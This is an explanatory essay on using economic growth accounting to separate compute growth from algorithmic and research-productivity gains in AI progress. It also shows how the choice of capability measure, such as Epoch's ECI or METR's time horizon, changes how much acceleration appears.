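# Growth accounting for AI capability: separating input growth from research productivity

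## How economists split growth into inputs and a residual

Growth accounting splits the growth of an output into the contribution of each measured input and a residual, which is the growth left over. Economists developed it in the middle of the twentieth century to study national economies, where the output is a country's production of goods and services and the main inputs are capital (buildings, machines, software) and labour. The residual is the growth rate of total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined inputs.

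The same kind of question applies to AI, where companies have built far more capable systems while buying more computing hardware, hiring more researchers and gathering more data. How much of the gain came from the larger inputs, and how much from using them better? The answer matters for forecasts because growth that depends on buying more hardware slows when money or electricity runs short. It also matters for claims that AI has begun to speed up its own development, which are largely claims about research productivity.

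### From a production function to a residual

The account starts from a production function, a rule giving the output Y that an economy can get from capital K and labour L at time t:

Y = F(K, L, t)

The function includes time because the same machines and workers can produce more in a later year than in an earlier one. So output can grow because K and L increase or because F shifts.

To separate the two, economists work with log growth rates. The log growth rate of a quantity is the yearly change in its natural logarithm. For small changes it is close to the ordinary percentage, so growth of 3% is a log rate of 0.0296, but a quantity that triples in a year grows by 200% and has a log growth rate of about 1.10. Economists use logs because they turn factors that multiply into terms that add. If one factor triples and another doubles, their product rises sixfold, and the log rates of 1.10 and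 0.69 sum to 1.79, the log of six, whereas the percentage increases of 200% and 100% don't sum to the product's 500%. AI inputs grow fast enough for this difference to matter, though national economies rarely do.

The other ingredient is elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input with the others fixed. If 1% more capital and no more labour would raise output by 0.3%, the elasticity of output with respect to capital is 0.3. Barro (1998), in *Notes on Growth Accounting*, differentiates the production function with respect to time and divides through by Y, which gives

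growth of Y = (elasticity of K × growth of K) + (elasticity of L × growth of L) + residual

and so

residual = growth of Y − (elasticity of K × growth of K) − (elasticity of L × growth of L)

Statisticians can measure the growth of Y, K and L, but to compute the residual they also need the elasticities, which they cannot observe directly. Robert Solow addressed this problem in his 1957 paper *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function* by inferring the elasticities from market prices.

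A firm in a competitive market keeps hiring until one more hour of labour adds output worth exactly the hourly wage. If the firm has revenue of $100 and a wage bill of $67, another 1% of labour would cost 67 cents. At the point where the firm stops hiring, that labour would also add 67 cents' worth of output, or 0.67% of revenue. The elasticity of output with respect to labour is therefore 0.67, which is labour's share of income. By the same argument, capital's elasticity equals capital's share. Both shares come from the national accounts, so economists don't have to work out the shape of the production function.

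One could instead regress output growth on input growth and use the coefficients as the elasticities. Barro advises against this, partly because capital and labour tend to grow faster when technology improves, so their coefficients would include some of technology's effect. Errors in the measured capital stock also distort the coefficients.

Suppose an economy's output grows 3% in a year while capital grows 4% and labour 1%, and capital earns one third of income and labour the rest. Capital contributes 4 × 1/3, or 1.33 percentage points, and labour contributes 1 × 2/3, or 0.67 points. Together they account for 2 of the 3 points, leaving a residual of 1 point. If capital's share were one half, the inputs would account for 2.5 points and the residual would halve. The residual depends on the weights whenever the inputs grow at different rates. In this example, raising capital's weight by 0.1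 lowers the residual by 0.3 points.

Government statisticians use the method routinely. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) reports that output in the United States' private nonfarm business sector grew 2.6% in 2025, while capital input grew 2.7% and labour input 1.1%. Combined inputs grew 1.7%, which implies a weight on capital of a little over a third. TFP grew 0.8%, which differs slightly from output growth minus input growth because the figures are rounded.

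### A measure of ignorance

Solow applied the formula to the American private nonfarm economy from 1909 to 1949, when output per hour of work roughly doubled, from 62 cents to $1.28 in constant prices. Over that period, the production function shifted up by a factor of about 1.8. Without that shift, output per hour would have reached only about 70 cents, so more capital per worker explained about 8 cents of the 65-cent rise. Solow called the other seven eighths technical change, a term he used for any shift in the function, including the effects of a better-educated workforce.

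Moses Abramovitz had reached much the same result a year earlier with simpler arithmetic. *Resource and Output Trends in the United States Since 1870* (1956) compared the decade 1869–78 with 1944–53. Net national product per person had about quadrupled, while hours worked per person had fallen by 6% and capital per person had tripled. With labour and capital weighted three to one, roughly their shares of income in the 1920s, combined input per person had risen by only 14%, so output per unit of input had risen by about 250%.

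The choice of index changes these numbers considerably, though productivity grew more than inputs in every version. When Abramovitz used the 1870s as the base period instead of the 1920s, he found input growth of 44% and productivity growth of 175%. The log formula, applied to the same figures with the same three-to-one weights, gives about 25% and 215%.

Abramovitz took the size of the residual as "some sort of measure of our ignorance" about the causes of growth, not as a discovery about technology, because economists knew little about what made productivity rise. The phrase stuck because economists don't measure technology directly, and the residual is whatever growth is left after they subtract the contribution of inputs. *Total Factor Productivity* (Hulten 2001) divides the residual into wanted parts, such as technical and organisational innovation, and unwanted parts, such as measurement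 error, omitted variables and a wrongly specified model.

Yearly figures make the mixture easy to see. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series, which the St. Louis Fed publishes from official data, shows American TFP rising 3.9% in 2021 and falling 1.1% in 2022. A loss of technical knowledge is an unlikely explanation for the fall. One known cause of such swings is that firms keep their plant through a slump but run it less. Hulten notes that a residual computed from the stock of capital then rises and falls with demand, which makes real breaks in the trend hard to date. An acceleration will be similarly hard to identify from a year or two of AI data.

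### What the method assumes

The residual equals the shift in the production function only under certain conditions. The list below gives four of them and describes how the residual changes when each one fails, using the worked example above (a residual of 1%) where a number helps.

- Constant returns to scale: doubling every input doubles output. If it more than doubles output, weights that sum to one are too small in total, and the gains from sheer size end up in the residual. Barro works through a case in which each firm's investment also teaches other firms something. Capital's true elasticity then exceeds its income share by some amount, and the residual is too high by that amount times capital's growth. An excess of 0.1 would account for 0.4 of the 1% in the example.
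- Competitive pricing: every input earns the value of what its last unit adds. If firms charge more than marginal cost, wages understate labour's elasticity. Suppose prices stand 12.5% above marginal cost and the statistician counts the profit as income from capital. Labour's true elasticity is then 0.75 instead of 0.67, capital's is 0.25, and the correct residual is 1.25%. Where an input has no market price, this route to the weights is closed altogether.
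- Correctly measured inputs. Any error in an input's growth rate, multiplied by its elasticity, goes into the residual with the opposite sign. If capital really grew 5.5% and not 4%, the residual is 0.5%.
- Efficiency gains that raise the products of all inputs alike. If technology makes each hour of labour 1.5% more effective every year and does nothing for capital, the residual is two thirds of 1.5%, or 1%. Should labour's share of income then fall to 0.6, the residual drops to 0.9% although the pace of invention has not changed.

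Hulten points out that the formula can be derived without assuming constant returns. Statisticians need that assumption only when they have no independent figure for the return on capital and assign capital whatever revenue is left after wages. The assumption of competitive pricing is harder to drop, because the method avoids estimating elasticities by using prices instead.

Economists have argued longest about measurement. Abramovitz suspected that the American figures understated input growth, because the workforce now included fewer teenagers and old men, and because the usual definition of capital left out spending on education, health and research. He still expected a large residual after every correction. In 1967, Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches argued that careful measurement should make the residual nearly disappear, a claim that Edward Denison disputed with some success.

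### Accounting and causation

Growth accounting does not explain why an input grew, even when everything is measured perfectly. Suppose firms invest a constant fraction of output. Better technology raises output, which raises investment, and the capital stock grows as a result. The growth from this added capital is counted as capital's contribution, although it would not have happened without the better technology.

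Hulten gives the extreme case of an economy on a steady growth path, where technical progress raises output per worker by 6% a year and capital per worker grows at the same rate. If capital's share of income is one third, standard growth accounting attributes 2 points of that growth to capital and 4 to TFP. Yet all 6 points are due to technical progress, because growth in output per worker would eventually stop without it. In the United States, output grew 4.15% a year between 1948 and 1966, and the residual was 1.42%. Hulten estimated that technical change accounted for 34% of this growth by the conventional method, and 64% when the capital it had induced was included.

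Jones (2016), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, rearranges the production function to measure capital relative to output instead of labour, reasoning that capital which merely keeps up with output is a consequence of productivity growth. In the worked example, output per worker grows 2% and capital per worker 3%. The standard method attributes 1 point of that 2% to capital and 1 to the residual. In Jones's version, the capital-output ratio grows 1% and has a weight of one half (capital's share divided by labour's), so it contributes 0.5 points and productivity contributes the other 1.5. US output per hour grew 2.5% a year from 1948 to 2013. Jones's method attributes 0.1 points of that growth to the capital-output ratio, 0.3 to changes in the composition of the workforce and 2.0 to TFP.

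Both splits are arithmetically correct and use the same data. The standard split takes capital growth as given and measures how far the production function shifted. Jones's split measures how much growth that shift caused, including growth from the investment it led to. The percentage of growth "due to" technology therefore depends on which split is used, and people who quote such a percentage often don't say which they chose.

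Causation also runs from inputs to technology, because the production function shifts partly as a result of research that firms pay for. Barro therefore treats growth accounting as a preliminary step, to be followed by an explanation of why the inputs and the residual grew as they did. At AI companies, causation runs in both directions. A more efficient training method makes a better product, the revenue from it buys more computing hardware, and researchers use some of that hardware to look for the next method.

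### Training compute and scaling laws

Applying the method to AI requires a measurable input, usually training compute. Training adjusts a model's parameters, a very large set of numbers, as the model processes data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a released model. For a standard language model in its main phase of training, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Training compute excludes the computing a company uses for experiments whose models it never releases and for running finished models.

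A scaling law is an empirical relationship between a model's performance and its size, data or training compute. Researchers find one by training a series of models, small to large, by the same method and recording each one's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Over wide ranges the loss follows a power law, at least after subtracting a floor below which it cannot fall, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by about the same percentage. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute cuts it by 11%. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and the slope of that line is an elasticity. AI researchers can therefore measure elasticities by experiment, whereas Solow had to infer them from wages and profits. Adding an input moves a model along the line. A training method that reaches the same loss with half the compute shifts the line itself,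 just as F shifts when an economy's technology improves.

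## Writing AI progress as a production account

When a better training method shifts the scaling line, researchers can express the size of the shift in compute. Algorithmic efficiency, A, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If a lab needs only a third of last year's compute to reach the same capability, A has tripled.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) builds a growth account around A. As a simple measure of A, it uses the time needed to train a model to the loss of GPT-2. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, and 2026, so on this measure A rose about 2.5-fold a year. The account has two levels. Capability depends on A and training compute, and A in turn depends on research. Each level has its own residual, so "the residual" in AI progress may mean either one.

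### Capability and effective compute

At the first level, algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T affect capability only through their product, A × T, which researchers call effective compute. Doubling A therefore raises capability by the same amount as doubling T. A lab with a better method can reach the old capability with less compute or a higher capability with the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) looks for algorithmic progress in both ways, by finding later models that matched an earlier one with less compute and by tracking how capability rose among models with similar compute budgets.

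The account also needs a number for capability. A capability index summarises a model's results across many tests in one figure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, fits its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to models' scores on many benchmarks. The index rises by roughly the same number of points each time compute grows by a given factor, so one can write

index = constant + k × ln(A × T)

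where the slope k is the number of points gained per natural-log unit of compute. Over a year this gives

index growth = k × (log growth of A + log growth of T)

and therefore

log growth of A = (index growth ÷ k) − log growth of T

This is the first residual, the counterpart of Solow's. Dividing by k converts unexplained index points into the extra compute that would have produced the same gain.

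*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) does not make that conversion. It measures how quickly people complete consulting, data-analysis and management tasks with help from language models. The log of task time fell by 0.083 a year as models improved, and larger training budgets explained 0.048 of the fall. The remaining 0.035 is "effectively the Solow residual of AI production". It is in units of time saved and includes both better algorithms and what users learned about working with the models.

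### A baseline

The illustrative baseline below assumes that the index rises 15 points a year, k is 6.5, and training compute grows 4.5-fold a year.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Log growth of training compute | ln 4.5 | 1.50 |
| Compute's contribution to the index | 6.5 × 1.50 | 9.8 points |
| Remainder | 15 − 9.8 | 5.2 points |
| Log growth of A | 5.2 ÷ 6.5 | 0.80 |
| Yearly growth factor of A | e^0.80 | 2.2-fold |

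Compute accounts for 65% of the rise in the index and better algorithms for 35%. The lab's effective compute grows about tenfold a year, 4.5-fold from larger training runs and 2.2-fold from better algorithms.

The three assumptions come from different periods. Epoch AI estimates that the best models gained about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year after. Another Epoch AI trend line shows a gain of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the slope of 6.5 by regressing the ECI on log training compute across models. Training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010, but little is known about the compute used for models released after 2024.

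The mixture matters because, if the rise is 8 points a year and the other two figures are unchanged, compute growth alone would more than account for the rise, and A would have shrunk by about a quarter each year before April 2024. But Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the efficiency of language-model training was tripling every year. So at least one of the baseline's figures must be wrong for the earlier period, and it may be wrong for the later one too.

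### Research as the source of efficiency

At the second level, A is an output, and the inputs are whatever labs spend on finding better methods. The usual equation is

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × R^λ

where dA/dt is the speed at which A rises and R is research effort. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ describes how much the growth rate rises when more research is done at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling effort multiplies the growth rate by only about 1.4, because teams working in parallel duplicate some of each other's results.

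The exponent β describes how fast the remaining improvements become harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate a given research effort can sustain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of gains labs can make only once: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. The last parameter, θ, covers everything else that affects how fruitful research is.

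The equation goes back to Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Earlier growth models had in effect set β to zero and λ to 1, which makes the growth rate proportional to the number of researchers. A country that doubled its researchers would permanently double its growth rate. Jones argued that the history of industrialised economies contradicted this prediction, and proposed a model with a positive β that fits the evidence. In this model, a fixed number of researchers produces slowing growth, and steady growth requires ever more researchers.

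For AI, Cunningham and colleagues build R from three inputs:

- human researchers, L;
- experimental compute, E, which a lab spends on research runs that do not become the released model;
- research inference compute, K, which a lab spends running AI systems that do research work. (K no longer stands for capital.)

The growth rate of R is an average of the growth rates of these inputs, weighted by each input's share of research spending. The shares serve as weights because each one equals the input's elasticity if the lab minimises its costs. Putting the three inputs into one index assumes that human and AI research face the same diminishing returns as A rises. This assumption allows forecasters to use the record of human research to predict the effect of AI research, but it could fail if AI systems are good at finding some kinds of improvement and poor at finding others.

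Cunningham and colleagues assume that R triples each year, since both the staff of leading labs and the supply of AI chips have grown at about that pace. They have no data on spending on K. They suspect that R has recently grown much faster, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Research productivity, the second residual

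The second-level account measures how much progress each unit of research produces. Research productivity is the growth rate of A divided by R, and its change over time is the second residual.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity in computer chips, crops, medicine and the whole American economy. In the 2017 working-paper version, they estimated national research effort by dividing investment in research and other intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers. Effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Most of that fall reflects the rise in effort, which brought no faster growth, and slower TFP growth accounts for the remaining factor of less than two. The density of transistors on a chip kept growing at about 35% a year, but sustaining that rate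 took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

The same arithmetic applied to AI gives a much faster decline in research productivity. Suppose A grows at the baseline's steady log rate of 0.80 while R triples each year. If R is 1 in the first year, research productivity is 0.80 that year, 0.27 the next and 0.09 the year after, so it falls by two thirds a year. The first residual stays large and positive, at 0.80.

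The two residuals can move in opposite directions. Suppose A grows 2.2-fold in one year and threefold in the next, while R triples between the two years. The first residual rises by more than a third, from 0.80 to 1.10, while research productivity falls by more than half, from 0.80 to 0.37. Two analysts using different definitions could therefore correctly report opposite changes in the residual.

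A fall in research productivity does not mean that researchers have become worse at their jobs. From the equation for the growth rate of A,

log growth of research productivity = log growth of θ − β × log growth of A − (1 − λ) × log growth of R

The middle term is the effect of harder problems, and the last is the effect of duplicated work. A lab could raise θ by hiring better people and giving them better tools, and still record falling productivity if the other two terms outweighed that increase. The definition is also demanding, because it counts a constant percentage gain in A as a constant flow of ideas. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

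This residual depends on how the account treats AI systems that do research. If R includes research inference compute, more AI work appears as growth in an input. If R leaves that compute out, the same work appears as a rise in θ, an apparent gain in the lab's research productivity. The growth of A is identical in both cases. Anyone claiming that AI has raised research productivity therefore needs to specify whether the AI's own work counts as part of the research effort.

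### The return to research

Forecasters want to know how much faster A would grow if research effort grew faster. They can get an answer from two growth rates, provided that A is growing steadily. Taking logs of the equation for the growth rate of A and differentiating with respect to time gives

log growth of (growth rate of A) = λ × growth of R − β × growth of A

where θ is constant and the growth rates on the right are log rates. If A grows at a constant rate, the left side is zero, so

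growth of A ÷ growth of R = λ ÷ β

This ratio is the return to research. A return of 1 means that, in the long run, each doubling of research effort doubles A. Cunningham and colleagues assume that A and R both triple each year, so the return is ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1. In the baseline, A grows more slowly, so the return is 0.80 ÷ 1.10 = 0.73.

Research productivity is what a unit of research achieves now, while the return to research is how much A grows for a given growth in research. If A and R both triple every year, the return stays at 1, but research productivity falls by two thirds each year.

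The formula requires steady growth because A responds to research with a delay. Suppose λ and β are both 1, so the true return is 1, and A and R have long been tripling every year. Now R starts to grow sixfold a year. The growth rate of A depends on the level of R, which has not yet had time to rise, so A grows only 4.1-fold in the first year. Dividing the log growth rates gives an apparent return of 0.78. The figure is 0.95 in the second year and approaches 1 after that. If research growth slowed instead, the ratio would be too high for a time. The formula is therefore least reliable when a lab's research inputs have just surged, as OpenAI's figure for coding inference suggests they did in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues do not expect the formula to hold if AI research starts to accelerate itself, and they leave measurement in that case to later work.

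*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) explains a separate drawback of steady growth. When A and R both grow exponentially, their logs are perfectly correlated, so the data can be used to estimate the ratio λ ÷ β but neither exponent separately. American TFP and research effort come close to this case, with a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of observations carry about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations would. Dividing the average growth rate of TFP, 1.41%, by that of research, 5.15%, gives a return of 0.27, and a full statistical model gives about 0.25. But this ratio can be calculated whether or not research causes TFP growth, and Erdil and colleagues could not reject the possibility that λ is zero, which would mean that the measured research effort had no effect on TFP.

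Forecasts of self-accelerating AI nevertheless depend heavily on this ratio. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress could speed up with human labour, compute and the other outside inputs held fixed. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which add to research effort, which produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates if the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the return to research, the response of research effort to capability, and the response of capability to A. If the return is 1 and the slope of capability on A is 6.5, each additional ECI point must raise research effort by at least 15% for progress to accelerate. With the baseline return of 0.73, the required increase is 21%.

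For comparison, Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 reported that Claude models multiplied their productivity by four. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 and get 9% per point. That is below both thresholds, even though they think the staff's figure is probably too high. They also think the gain per point has been rising, so the average understates the most recent gain.

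Tadepalli models the same feedback differently, separating the range of research tasks AI can do from how much research it does per unit of compute. Progress can sustain its own acceleration only if both improve fast enough. The return on the efficiency side must exceed 1, and the estimate is 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress affects the result more than all the model's other inputs combined, so these forecasts mainly lack a good measurement of the first residual.

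### When compute contributes twice

The first-level account treats A and T as separate sources of growth. They stop being separate if labs need compute to find better algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, examine the case in which experimental compute is the only input that limits research, so R is simply E. Under steady growth, the log growth of A is then λ ÷ β times the log growth of E. If experimental and training compute grow at the same rate,

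growth of capability = elasticity × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of compute

where the elasticity is the response of capability to training compute. The 1 in the bracket stands for larger training runs, and λ ÷ β stands for the better algorithms that come from more experiments.

Suppose that, in the baseline, experimental compute also grows 4.5-fold a year and is the sole cause of the growth in A. The return to research is then 0.80 ÷ 1.50, or 0.53, and compute accounts for all 15 index points, with 9.8 coming directly and 5.2 through experiments. If the log growth of both kinds of compute halved, to about 2.1-fold a year, the index would eventually rise by only 7.5 points a year. A forecaster who took the growth of A as given would halve only the direct contribution and predict 10.1 points. Both forecasts start from the same first-level split, but only the second-level model includes the effect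 of slower compute growth on A.

Whitfill and colleagues measure capability by time horizon, a metric from the AI evaluation group METR. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes with 50% reliability. They combine their own model with OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows towards the end of the decade. They project that AI models will reach a one-month time horizon in 2033, whereas extrapolating the trend gives 2029.

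They tested part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes share nearly the same algorithms. Log time horizon rose almost linearly with log training compute, and a single slope fitted both families well, although the gains levelled off somewhat at the highest compute levels. This supports the first-level equation but provides no evidence that experiments drive A, because the comparison holds algorithms fixed.

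Whitfill and colleagues also used the measured slope to compute the first residual and found that A grew about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9-fold to 37-fold. This interval is too wide to settle how much of the progress came from algorithms, let alone how much of the algorithmic progress came from experimental compute.

The assumption that researchers are never the constraint is strong, and it rules out an acceleration driven by AI labour alone. Whitfill and colleagues relax it by adding human researchers as a second input. With estimates for OpenAI, halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small partly because OpenAI's staff has grown much more slowly than its compute. The result would change more if AI systems could supply large amounts of research labour that needed few experiments.

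Growth in compute can also add to the first residual, even without any research. Writing capability as a function of A × T assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) break progress down into individual innovations and find that a few save far more at large scale, while many others show little difference. Those few account for 88% of the estimated total efficiency gain, measured in logs. Growth in training budgets, more than the passage of time, may therefore explain most of the measured progress in algorithms.

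Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. As long as A is larger than T, labs have better algorithms than their hardware can exploit, and capability equals T squared. Tripling compute then raises capability ninefold. An analyst who assumes that capability equals A × T will attribute a factor of three to compute and the other factor of three to algorithms, even though algorithms have not improved. If compute stopped growing in this example, even a large improvement in algorithms would add nothing to capability.

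They also offer a less pessimistic reading of the evidence. Labs that expect to train ever larger models have strong reason to look for methods that work best at large scale, and little reason to look for methods that would help a small run. If their supply of compute were fixed, they might look for different methods and find them, so the past dependence of A on T would not show how fast A could grow with fixed compute.

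## Choosing the measure of capability

Calculating the first residual requires a measure of capability, but AI has no natural counterpart to GDP. Statisticians can add up an economy's cars, haircuts and software because each has a price, so a car that costs as much as 500 haircuts counts as much as 500 haircuts. A language model can write code, answer chemistry questions and translate letters, but companies sell access to the whole model, so no market prices better chemistry answers relative to better code. Researchers have test scores instead, but no prices for weighting one test against another.

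Growth accounting compares the sizes of gains, so it needs a scale on which equal steps mean equal amounts of progress. A rise from 120 to 130 must represent as much progress as a rise from 150 to 160. A ranking of models doesn't provide this. The zero point and unit size can be arbitrary, as in Celsius and Fahrenheit. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) treats two capability measures as equivalent if one equals the other multiplied by a positive constant and shifted by another constant, and its results about growth hold for every measure in such a family. This kind of change preserves the ratio of one year's gain to the next year's, but not percentage growth. For example, a rise from 130 to 150 is 15%, but the same rise is 67% after subtracting 100 from every score.

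### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI builds its index from benchmark scores by a method that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out. Each model has an ability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the method assumes that

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steep when the questions are all about equally hard, because models then go quickly from failing most of them to answering most of them. Rearranging gives

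ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = α × (C − D)

The left side is the log-odds of the score. One extra unit of ability is assumed to add the same amount to a benchmark's log-odds whatever the model's starting ability, which gives the index its equal steps.

Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted the equation by least squares to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models tested on both an old, easy benchmark and a newer, harder one link the two, so the index can compare models that have no benchmark in common. The data don't determine the units, because doubling every C and D while halving every slope predicts the same scores, as does adding a constant to every C and D. They therefore set the slope of one benchmark, the common-sense test WinoGrande, to 1 and its difficulty to 0. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an ability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65. For the published index, Epoch AI stretches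 and shifts the scale so that these two models score 130 and 150, which makes one original unit worth about 24 points. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported a new record of 161 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

With a single benchmark, the equation reduces to the log-odds of that benchmark's score. This is the simplest capability index, and it can show progress speeding up when the raw percentage shows it slowing down. Suppose the best score rises from 50% to 80% in one year and to 95% in the next. The gain in percentage points halves, from 30 to 15, while the gain in log-odds grows slightly, from 1.39 to 1.56. But a single benchmark is a noisy measure of capability. *A Rosetta Stone* tested how well various measures predict the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The combined index explained 85% of the variation, the log-odds on GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions) explained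 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%.

Single benchmarks also saturate. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model's score rises from 50% to 73% as its ability goes from equal to the benchmark's difficulty to one unit above it. The score rises only from 98.2% to 99.3% as ability goes from four units above to five, and a few faulty questions would hide that difference. If 2% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores 98%, and its estimated ability is only 3.9 units above the benchmark's difficulty.

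Adding harder benchmarks postpones this problem but creates another. When nearly every model fails a new benchmark, the scores all lie on the flat bottom of the curve, so the benchmark's difficulty is hard to estimate. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Epoch AI refits all the scores together as results arrive, so a model's index value can change even when its own results have not. The latest values are therefore among the most likely to change, and they matter most to anyone looking for an acceleration.

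Other indices rank models in much the same order as the ECI. *Frontier Lag* (2026) compared the ECI with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Across 53 models, the rank correlation was 0.918 and the linear correlation was 0.934. Even with correlations this high, the relationship between the two scales could be curved enough to change an estimate of acceleration.

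### METR's time horizon

METR's measure has units that anyone can understand. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, from picking out a script in a list of four files (3 seconds) to speeding up a program that tests trading strategies (8 hours). They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. They then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted, for each model,

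probability of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

where t is the task's length for a human and β describes how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted h is the 50% time horizon, since the probability is one half when t equals h. The equation has the same form as the ECI's, with the logarithm of human time in place of a difficulty estimated from the models' own results.

Some choices in defining the measure change its level but not its growth rate. Horizons at 80% reliability are four to six times shorter than at 50%, but between 2019 and early 2025 they doubled every 204 days, compared with 207 days at 50%. The choice of which humans to time has a similar effect. On a set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, but a constant factor of that kind cancels out of a growth rate.

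If estimates of task time are off by a factor that varies with task length, the error does not cancel out of the growth rate. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems with estimated completion times, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models released in 2024. They suggest that the benchmark's estimates, which assume an engineer familiar with the code, may understate the time an outsider needs, especially for easy problems. Underestimating short tasks by a larger factor than long ones makes the same improvement in models look like a larger multiple.

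Changes to METR's task suite have had a smaller effect of the same kind. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the main models. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the log growth rate from 1.53 to 1.93 a year, or from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold annual growth. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and the first GPT-4's fell by 35%. Since 2024 the doubling time on the new tasks has been 89 days. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, reports a more recent METR estimate of 129 days for the period since 2023, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158.

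The suite is also running out of difficult tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The public series stops in May 2026 with an early version of Claude Mythos. Humans timed only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more; the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours as illegitimate, and METR has lowered its figure for Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about 12. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* advises against taking the 12-hour figure literally because it depends on few very long tasks.

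Even within its reliable range, the time horizon measures capability in equal steps only if each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by letting difficulty follow a flexible curve instead of a straight line in log time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose nearly in a straight line elsewhere. So going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curves also predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's method did, on all twelve of the paper's scores.

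Their analysis also estimates an ability for each AI system, similar to the C in the ECI, without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's original horizons. Because METR fitted a straight line across the flat stretch, its original horizons track ability better than the corrected ones do. Growth accounting can therefore use the logarithm of METR's published horizon as an ability index over the range measured so far, even where the figure in minutes is wrong. This may not hold for tasks of weeks or months, where the curve could turn flat or steep again.

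### How relabelling changes the growth rate

Any index can be rescaled by a formula that keeps the models in the same order, but unless the formula is a straight line, it will change how fast they appear to improve. The table shows three hypothetical models released a year apart, with ECI gains that match the pace before and after April 2024. It converts their scores to time horizons at 5 ECI points per doubling, the rough rate Epoch AI found when it launched the index, with a score of 150 set to four hours. The last row gives their scores on a benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.2 per ECI point.

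| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C | First gain | Second gain | Second year's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 127 | 135 | 150 | 8 | 15 | 1.9 times the first |
| Log time horizon, in doublings from A | 0 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 1.9 times the first |
| Time horizon, in minutes | 10 | 30 | 240 | 20 | 210 | 10 times the first |
| Score on one benchmark | 35% | 73% | 98% | 38 | 25 | two thirds of the first |

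Depending on the measure, progress across the same three models nearly doubles in speed, speeds up tenfold or slows down. The acceleration would also disappear if every ECI point above 135 counted as 8/15 of a point, since both gains would then be 8. The models would be the same, and an analyst could not use any ranking of them to decide which version of the scale to use.

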